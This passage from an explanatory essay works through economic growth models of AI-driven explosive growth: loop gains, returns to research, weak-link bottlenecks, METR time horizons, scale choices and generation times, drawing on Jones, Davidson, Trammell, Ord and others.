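Each law has a return built into it. If ideas rise by 1% and stay there, capital eventually rises by 1/(1 − α) percent, since extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. If capital rises by 1% and stays there, ideas eventually end up β/(1 − φ) percent higher than they would have been. The product of the two is the loop gain, the percentage that comes back to ideas from a 1% rise in ideas:

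β/((1 − α)(1 − φ)).

If the loop gain is above 1, each round of feedback returns more than went into it, and there is a finite-time singularity. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero unless the population grows.

With α, β and φ all equal to a half, the loop gain is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, so this economy reaches a singularity even though people still do half of the work in each sector. In the original paper, ideas enter goods production with an exponent σ, which multiplies the loop gain, so Jones gives the condition for this example as 2σ > 1. The formula above assumes σ = 1.

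| Machines' share of goods tasks (α) | Machines' share of research tasks (β) | Effect of past ideas (φ) | Loop gain | Long-run growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | singularity |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | exponential |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | exponential |
| 1/3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | growth rate falls |
| 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 3.3 | singularity |

This is the condition whose faulty proof Trammell corrected. Aghion and colleagues had multiplied the two growth rates together, as in their second example, but the last step failed. In ChatGPT's shorter proof, which Jones published in January 2026, the exponents m and n are β/(1 − α) and 1/(1 − φ), and their product is the loop gain.

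Trammell and Korinek reach the condition more quickly by assuming that capital stays proportional to output, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to A^(β/(1−α) − (1−φ)), and this exponent is positive exactly when the loop gain is above 1.

The shortcut gives the right threshold but overstates the feedback beyond it, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates instead of staying proportional to it. When all three parameters equal 1/2, the shortcut gives ideas a feedback exponent of 1/2, while the exact solution gives 1/4. In the exact solution, with T years left before the singularity, capital grows at a rate of 6/T, ideas at 4/T and output at 7/T, so output's feedback exponent is 1/7.

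Even with a loop gain of 2, an economy on this path that starts with 3% growth takes 233 years to reach the singularity. Its growth rate reaches 30% in year 210, when output is ten million times its starting level.

### When ideas get harder to find

The value of φ matters so much because it could explain why technology has not improved any faster over the past century, even though the number of researchers in rich countries has risen enormously. In Charles Jones's 1995 explanation, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, each new idea takes more research than the last, so a constant growth rate requires an ever-larger research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows down.

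In this model the growth rate of ideas is S^λ/A^(1−φ), where S is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. For the growth rate to stay constant, the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, so ideas grow at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of S. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) measures the returns to research. If it is one third, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises the level of technology by 26%.

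Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of the ratio. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about a third for the whole economy. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu raise this to about three-fifths, because they find the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. AI would avoid that problem, since a lab can run many copies of its best model. For computer chips the ratio is about 5, because chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce that improves it. For AI software the ratio appears to be above 1.

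AI changes this model because AI researchers are a product of the research. The effective number of AI researchers is roughly the amount of computing power times the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Better software therefore means more researchers on the same chips. If A now stands for software efficiency and computing power is constant, S is proportional to A, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

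A^(λ − (1 − φ)).

With human researchers, the exponent on A is −(1 − φ), which is negative, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With AI researchers, the exponent becomes λ − (1 − φ). If λ is larger than 1 − φ, meaning the returns to research are above 1, the exponent is positive and growth is hyperbolic.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a simple test for this, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If it doubles twice, there are four times as many AI researchers. They have to do twice as much work to double the total again, so this doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If software efficiency doubles exactly once, each doubling of research takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. If it completes only a third of a doubling, as in Bloom and colleagues'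 figure for the whole economy, each doubling of research takes about 60% longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the returns above 1. For general technology, the returns seem too low for research automation alone to cause an explosion, so the outcome also depends on what machines can do in the rest of the economy. If machines do all research and a share α of goods production, the loop gain is above 1 when the returns to research are larger than 1 − α. With returns of a third, machines must do more than two-thirds of the work in goods production. With returns of three-fifths, they must do more than two-fifths, which is slightly above capital's exponent of a third today.

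Automating research still speeds up growth below the threshold. With returns of a third, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run technological growth would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They also expect a temporary burst of faster growth. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Technology could therefore advance very fast for years before growth settles at a modest constant rate.

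### Many sectors and one loop

These examples have a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network in which progress in one research sector raises productivity in others. AI links the sectors through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips provide more AI labor, which further improves software and chips. In the economic loop, AI labor raises output, part of which funds more chips and research.

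Growth is "explosive" in their sense, meaning superexponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a model built from power laws, superexponential growth is always Type II, because a loop gain above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that whether an economy passes the test depends only on three things: labor's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using published estimates for the first two, they find that AI needs to do only 13% of the tasks people do now, if the share is the same in every sector.

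A rough calculation, simpler than their model, shows why the figure is so low. Let AI labor be the number of chips times their quality times software efficiency, and suppose it rises by 1%. The table shows how much additional AI labor this would eventually produce through each sector if AI did all the work there. The calculation assumes that returns are 1 for software, 5 for chips and a third for other technology, and that labor receives two-thirds of income.

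| Sector where AI works | How it leads to more AI labor | Additional AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | better chips | 5% |
| Software research | more efficient software | 1% |
| Goods production | more output, which buys more chips | 1% |
| Other research | better technology, more output, more chips | 0.5% |
| Total | | 7.5% |

If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, the loop gain is 7.5 × f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%. Chip research accounts for most of the gain. If the returns to chip research were half as high, the threshold for f would be 20%. With only one kind of technology, and no improvement in the machines that do the work, the threshold would be 67%. Davidson and colleagues give chips even more weight relative to goods, and find that automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward an explosion as automating a task in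 goods production.

Growth also speeds up before the threshold, mostly close to it. In the rough calculation, the long-run growth rate doubles when AI does 7% of tasks and is almost nine times as high at 12%. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling at 8%. Up to 13%, the growth rate is constant in the long run, so an economy could grow several times faster than today and still be on an exponential path.

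Davidson and colleagues' best-known result assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In their simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, a singularity follows within six years. In the rough calculation, software contributes 1 to the loop gain and the other sectors contribute 5% of 6.5, for a total of 1.33.

A loop gain of 1.33 is smaller than the 2 in the partial-automation example, which took 233 years, so the difference in time must come from the initial growth rate. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months. Together these amount to continuous growth of roughly 230% a year. A quantity growing that fast needs a feedback exponent of only about 0.07 to reach its singularity in six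 years. But part of the growth in computing power comes from companies spending a rising share of their income on chips, and that share cannot rise forever.

### Disputed parameters

Every threshold above depends on the returns to research, which nobody can measure well. The estimate of 5 for chips assumes that all the improvement came from the industry's own research. If advances in optics or chemistry contributed, the returns are lower. The six-year result is even more sensitive to the returns to software research. If they are 0.6 instead of 1, the loop gain in the rough calculation drops from 1.33 to 0.93, and the singularity disappears.

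Trammell and Korinek also point to research that needs real-world data. If AI systems learn mainly from what people and firms do, progress may depend on the size of the economy as well as the number of virtual researchers. A million AI scientists would then run short of data, and software progress could not take off on its own.

The semi-endogenous model could be wrong. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* raises the concern that people who study AI and growth have relied on it too heavily. The model's supporters point out that research effort has had to grow even to keep individual products improving at a steady rate. But that would also happen if firms improve a product until further gains become too hard and then replace it with a new one. The number of product lines could grow with the population, so that adding researchers would lead to more products but not faster growth.

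Models of this kind often include a different mechanism that slows growth. A firm invests in research because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it. If AI makes innovations arrive faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, so the firm has less reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues describe an extreme case in which machines do the first stage of every innovation and people do the second. As the time between innovations shrinks to zero, the reward for human research does too, and growth tapers off.

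The models above all also assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they know what to try next. He adds another input, parallelization technology, which is whatever lets many researchers usefully work at once, such as better simulators or software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

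The form of growth depends on how fast this input improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds and there is an explosion. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once but does not keep raising it. In Trammell's model, returns to software research above 1 are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion. He adds that hardly anyone has tried to measure how well AI research can run in parallel.

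A limit on the pace of research can also turn a Type II explosion into a Type I. If machines do all the work, including research, but research has the maximum pace that Trammell and Korinek describe, then output is Y = AK with steady progress and there is no singularity.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

The 13% threshold also relies on Zeira's formula, in which machines can make up for slow progress on human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that machines cannot make up for it, because some tasks are weak links that production cannot do without. They estimate how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States, build a model in which machines gradually take over both goods production and research, and use it to simulate future growth.

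Growth in their simulation speeds up slowly, reaching at least 5% a year at some point in the next 75 years. Output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with three endings. In one, machines eventually do every task and income becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them. The third lies in between, with a constant share of income going to capital. For the first 75 years, output per person is almost the same in all three, so knowing the correct long-run growth law would help little in predicting living standards this century.

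Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and that neither their 13% figure nor their six-year calculation accounts for them. They agree that if AI labor piles up on the tasks it can already do, each addition is worth less and growth trails off. But they argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes on new tasks fast enough. They also grant that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity.

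Both sides therefore accept that an explosion is possible and that tasks still done by people would slow it down. They differ on how quickly AI will take over those tasks. Jones and Tonetti base the pace on seventy years of machines replacing people in farms, factories and offices, while the six-year result starts from an economy where AI already does all software research. Whether history is a good guide depends on whether AI can learn most human tasks within a few years or the last few remain as hard to automate as they have been in the past.

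## Checking which quantity is accelerating

Software efficiency becomes infinite in some of the models above, while ideas or output become infinite in others. A forecast of explosive growth may concern any of these quantities, and an explosion in one does not necessarily lead to an explosion in another. The choice of scale also matters, because two researchers who measure the same progress on different scales can classify its growth differently.

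### What a change of scale does to the label

In the standard statistical model of games such as chess, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Ignoring draws, a player of strength 10 wins ten games against a player of strength 1 for every game lost. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase adds 400 points. Ord points out that researchers who describe chess programs as improving only linearly are using the Elo scale. The same programs are improving exponentially in strength.

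Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent of strength 1, and that its strength then follows one of the earlier paths.

| Path | Strength | Elo rating | Chance of beating the fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | straight line, about 5 points a year | approaches 100% but never gets there |
| C | Type I | speeds up, but more slowly than an exponential | approaches 100% but never gets there |
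| Doubly exponential | Type I | exponential | approaches 100% but never gets there |
| D | singularity in year 33.3 | singularity in year 33.3 | reaches 100% in year 33.3 |

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line and doubly exponential growth into an exponential, but it doesn't change the date of a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite number before that date, so does its logarithm. The logarithm does make the singularity harder to anticipate. On Path D the rating gains 400 points in the first 30 years, 400 in the next three and another 400 in under four months.

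Raising a quantity to a power changes its growth rate and feedback exponent but not its type of growth. The square of Path D starts out growing at 6% instead of 3% and has a feedback exponent of 1/2 instead of 1, but its singularity comes in the same year. A feedback exponent therefore depends on which quantity is measured. In the partial-automation example, the exponent was 1/4 for ideas and 1/7 for output, although ideas and output became infinite on the same date.

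Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar, so if one has a singularity, the other does too, though one can grow superexponentially when the other does not. The chance of winning is not similar to either, because it cannot exceed 100%. On Path D it rises smoothly to 100% along the curve 1/(2 − 0.03t).

Economists agree on measuring output in money at constant prices, but AI researchers have no such unit for intelligence. Ord notes that even if researchers agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them, and that decision can make the same progress exponential or linear.

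### Time between failures and METR's time horizon

Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a system runs between mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 hours of work, and its developers reduce that number by three each year. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at first, 20 hours after nearly 17 years and 1,000 hours in year 33. It becomes infinite in year 33.3. This is Path D multiplied by ten, even though the number of mistakes falls by the same small amount every year. If the developers instead removed 3% of the remaining mistakes each year, the time between mistakes would grow exponentially, without a singularity.

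Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the center remains in any coordinates, and Ord calls it an essential singularity. An infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because it only means that reliability has reached 100%.

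The time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI capability, works in much the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model has the same chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of work, its time horizon is 0.69 times its average time between failures. An infinite horizon would then mean that the model makes no mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses. Such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems could still solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would speed up the feedback between AI systems and their successors by much, because the horizon measures a duration, not a speed.

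*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the trend from version 1.1 of METR's task set. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223 days), and has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). These doubling times correspond to continuously compounded growth rates of 129% and 193% a year.

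These figures could mean that the horizon switched from one exponential to a faster one around 2023, or that its growth rate is rising continuously. Tadepalli treats the recent rate as constant because it covers the period in which the best AI systems have been helping with research. Ord describes the growth as exponential and perhaps superexponential. Two doubling times are not enough to tell which reading is right, and they are even weaker evidence about a singularity. If the horizon is on a power-law path and now growing at 193% a year, it becomes infinite in about six months with a feedback exponent of 1, and in just over five years with an exponent of 0.1.

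Newer models may not do much to distinguish the two readings either. The longest tasks in the set take people 16 hours, and METR says it cannot estimate horizons beyond that. At the recent pace, horizons grow from one hour to 16 in about 17 months, so they would reach that limit just as the two readings started to differ. The choice of a 50% success rate does not affect the argument, because METR found the same doubling time at 80%.

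### From better AI to faster research

A longer horizon lets AI systems do more kinds of research work, but they also need enough computing power to do it. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a given set of chips can deliver on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the number of chips and human researchers constant and asks when progress would still accelerate.

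Tadepalli converts time horizons into a share of tasks automated by using the times people took on 96 of METR's tasks and assuming that AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After four doublings, people do less than 3% of the work they did at the start. The share of tasks automated therefore approaches a limit even though the horizon grows exponentially.

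For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, where anything above 1 is fast enough. For efficiency, this is the returns to software research from the previous section. For capability, it is the number of times the amount of research possible with unlimited AI labor doubles when total research doubles. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The slower of the two limits overall progress, so the efficiency estimate puts an explosion close to the borderline, while someone who looked only at time horizons would think the threshold was cleared by a wide margin.

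The estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from a single input, how quickly the computing power AI models need for the same task falls, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

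An explosion in efficiency might not bring general intelligence either. Ord calls it a labor explosion, because the amount of AI work that the chips can do becomes unlimited. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing power might not improve AI systems at tasks without checkable answers.

### An intelligence explosion with ordinary output

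In their fourth example, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider how growth in intelligence affects output. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity. AI improves itself, so cognitive productivity grows at a rate proportional to a positive power of its level, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Output would become infinite too if the economy could do without physical tasks. But they think physical tasks are clearly essential, so the direct effect on output could be modest.

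Suppose that cognitive productivity follows Path D, that physical productivity stays constant, and that each kind of task initially accounts for half of all costs. With an elasticity of substitution of a half, output after t years is 2/(2 − 0.03t). Its growth rate is 1.5% a year at the start and reaches 3% in year 33.3, when cognitive productivity becomes infinite. The economy is then twice its original size, and it cannot grow further until physical productivity rises.

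A superintelligent AI could presumably help raise physical productivity by inventing better machines. If research required only thought, physical productivity would explode as well, and so would output. If research also requires building prototypes and waiting for experiments, physical tasks limit research just as they limit production.

### What infinite software is worth

The same reasoning shows how much output would rise if some part of the economy became infinitely productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies it to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. He calculates that unlimited software would make people only about 2% richer.

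An elasticity of a half makes this easy to see, because the economy then works like a process whose stages follow one another. Each task takes up part of the time needed to make a unit of output, and its share of the time equals its share of costs. If software's 2% drops to zero, the process takes 98% as long as before, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

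(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks in question. This table gives the factor for several cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labor (a third of GDP) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
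| 95% of the economy | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. The elasticity matters little for software but a great deal for the economy as a whole, and economists don't know it well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labor. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, now taken to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2.

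Computers are Jones's main historical evidence for weak links. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computer prices fell so quickly that computers' share of GDP is still only a few percent, and US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

The calculation assumes a fixed list of automated tasks, which is an important limitation. A company with unlimited software would also use it to take over work that people do today, which would raise s. Jones and Tonetti simulate how quickly that happens.

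### Growth that may explode and still look ordinary

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a person, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor does it. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Part of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines at their tasks much faster than they improve people at theirs. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

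Jones and Tonetti fitted this model to the US private business sector. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks and estimate the share done by machines in each period, which rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining these shares with official data on productivity and capital income, they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

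These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation actually ran at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap between machines and people would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also had to assume how fast people improve at their own tasks, and chose 0.5% a year by introspection.

Their published numbers have also changed. The previous section's forecast, which puts output per person 19% above trend in 2060, comes from an early version. In the March 2026 version, the gain by 2060 is 13%, and growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. The charts in Jones's May 2026 talk are slightly more optimistic. In every version, output in 2040 is only about 3% or 4% higher than it would be without acceleration.

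An increase in growth of half a percentage point over half a century would be hard to notice, since growth differs by more than that between good and bad decades. The model's three endings look alike over that period. In the ending where people keep some tasks forever, Jones and Tonetti set the share of those tasks at 3%, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year.

The ending in between, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, has a loop gain, which they call Φ, of 0.95. That is just short of an explosion, and with a population growing at 1% a year it gives long-run growth of

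0.95 × 1%/(1 − 0.95) = 19% a year.

By the definitions used here, this is a faster exponential, though growth takes a very long time to reach the faster rate. That label depends on tiny differences in Φ. The long-run rate would be 9% with Φ at 0.9 and 32% with Φ at 0.97, and any value above 1 would bring a singularity. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, especially from ChatGPT's estimates of what machines did in 1950.

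Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future with much faster growth, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long doubling trend in computer chips. In this scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the May 2026 version, growth rises from 4.7% at the start to 7.3% around 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income is about three times its old trend in 2040 and more than twenty times by around 2050. In the slightly slower March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

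Weak links slow even this economy, which has a loop gain of 2.06. If the feedback ran through a single quantity, an economy with that gain and the March version's initial growth of 4.2% would reach its singularity in about 23 years. The simulated economy, which starts in 2020, takes about 40. The calendar dates deserve little weight, because the scenario begins with growth at more than twice the rate the United States has had. The scenario assumes that machines everywhere start improving like computers, and it is not evidence that they will.

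### Critics of the slow path

Some critics think the model overstates how much human tasks hold back growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that nothing about the model is particularly "AI", since a growth economist would have recognized all of its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also gives AI no feedback loop of its own, because better AI speeds up research only by raising overall output. Davidson and colleagues include such a loop, which is one reason their simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

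Coey also questions the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that either people or machines do each task. Under that assumption, better computers don't make workers any better at the tasks that remain human, but in practice many people use AI as a helper. If AI made people 3% better each year at the tasks they keep, instead of 0.5%, even an economy where some tasks always stayed human would keep growing at 3% a year. Coey suggests treating AI agents as a third kind of worker, whose numbers rise with investment. If these agents could do the remaining human tasks, that would amount to full automation, so the disagreement becomes whether they can.

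Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects mainly to the pace. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity of substitution would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labor. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates also end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI systems to have affected them much.

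The evidence for this faster pace is largely METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks, which Bayesian Investor expects to generalize to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, because the horizon measures work on a computer. Even an infinite horizon would not show that AI could rewire an old building or calm a confused patient at night, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot-car races of 2005. However, a general-purpose robot would not have to master each task separately, and past automation includes no such machine.

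*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. The share of tasks that people still do is a more direct test of those views than any benchmark. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share was 19% in 2023 and has been shrinking by about 1.7% of its value each year. At that pace, people would still do about 16% of tasks in 2033, whereas Bayesian Investor forecasts that they will do almost none of the tasks that growth depends on.

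## Allowing for the time each round of growth takes

Growth laws of the form dY/dt = f(Y) treat feedback as instant, but real gains take time to produce further gains. A factory adds nothing to output until it is finished, and a new AI model cannot help design its successor until it is trained. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short for most people to notice, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but a round of AI research can take months.

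### Steps of fixed length

A difference equation replaces the smooth curve with a series of rounds. If Yₙ is output after n rounds, then

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + f(Yₙ).

If each round takes a year, only 40 rounds fit into 40 years. Each round adds a finite amount, so output in year 40 is finite. The same argument works for any date and any growth law f, so no f produces a singularity when rounds have a fixed length. Ord gives the example of f(A) = A², which leads to a singularity in continuous time but only to doubly exponential growth in rounds. With f(A) = e^A, the level after n rounds is a tower of n exponentials, which is still finite.

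Path D, which has a singularity in year 33.3, looks like this if growth comes once a year:

| Year | Path D, continuous | Path D in yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 12.3 |
| 37 | none | 105 |
| 39 | none | 6,086 |
| 40 | none | 1.1 million |
| 41 | none | 37 billion |

For the first twenty years the two curves differ by 6% or less. They separate once a year's growth becomes large compared with the level of output, because the continuous economy earns growth on its gains immediately, while the stepwise economy does so only from the next year. Output in the stepwise economy is still finite at year 33.3, and it reaches 100 about four years later than in the continuous one. With monthly steps, the delay is only four and a half months. Path A changes little, since 33 years of growth at 3% leave output only 1.5% lower with yearly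 compounding.

The stepwise economy still grows very fast, with the number of digits in its output roughly doubling every year from about year 38. Output grows 184-fold between years 39 and 40 and about 33,500-fold the year after. That second increase is fifteen doublings, or one every 24 days, even though a round still takes a year. The doubling time depends on both the length of a round and how much output grows in it, so it can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

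Firms do not all finish their projects on the same day, so an economy grows more smoothly than this. If projects finish every day but each takes a year, the speed of growth today depends on output a year ago, and the growth law becomes dY/dt = f(Y(t − 1)). Ord points out that a fixed delay also prevents a singularity. Growth during any year depends only on output in the year before, which is finite.

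### Steps that get shorter

Rounds may also speed up as technology improves. Ord's theorem covers this case. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to the level A. There is a singularity if and only if

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and they add only a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, the level never passes it. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and the level passes every finite value by then.

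If round n takes 1/n years, the times form the harmonic series, which has no finite total, so there is no singularity. If round n takes 1/2ⁿ years instead, the times are six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and infinitely many rounds fit into one year. The dividing line is the same as for the blow-up condition, so even times of 1/n^1.01 years shrink fast enough to have a finite total.

How the level grows depends on both the pace of the rounds and the gain from each.

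| Gain in each round | Rounds of fixed length | Round n takes 1/n years | Round n takes 1/2ⁿ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a fixed amount | linear | exponential | singularity |
| multiplies by a fixed factor | exponential | doubly exponential | singularity |
| squares the level | doubly exponential | triply exponential | singularity |

The last column has a singularity even when each round adds the same small amount, which is why Ord regards shrinking generation time as the main driver. But output can still be small just before one. An economy that starts at 1 and adds 1 in each round has an output of only 21 when it is 30 seconds from the singularity.

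Ord offers a more extreme pair of examples. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level passes 2, 8 and 2,048, and after 25 months it has 620 digits, yet there is never a singularity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to the level. After 25 months the level has risen by about 2. The singularity arrives after a century, and a year before it the level has risen by only about 460.

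### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The idea of a shrinking generation time goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, who asked what would happen once AI systems did computer research. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years as long as the researchers work at a constant pace. Then AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to

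2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each time speed doubles, the time left before the singularity halves, so speed is inversely proportional to the time left. This is the same curve as Path D, except that it rises in steps. The singularity still occurs because each step is shorter than the last.

Solomonoff's own model is continuous and includes money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers, and every two years once AI systems match the whole human community of computer scientists and work alongside it. Let c be the size of the combined community, with c = 1 for people alone, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

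dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c,

where R is the rate of spending. At R = 1, a year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. Any positive R leads to a singularity, after roughly 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21½ years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore delays it less than fivefold.

Solomonoff expected R to be about 0.1, based on a budget of $10 million a year when a machine community cost $100 million. At that value, the community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the singularity. Computing costs are then halving every two weeks, which would require a new generation of hardware at least that often. He took the infinite result as a sign that the equations had broken down, and thought the steady fall in computing costs was the assumption most likely to fail. Past progress had depended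 on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that knowledge W determines computer speed V. He began with V = e^W, so each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, speed becomes infinite in finite time. This singularity arrives one doubling time of the earlier exponential growth after computers' contribution matches people's.

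Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between V and W. V = W gave exponential growth, and V = W² gave a singularity. Ord's theorem explains why. If computers do all the work and each new piece of knowledge takes time 1/V, the nth piece takes 1/n when V = W, which shrinks too slowly for a singularity, and 1/n² when V = W², which shrinks fast enough.

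### A floor on the length of a round

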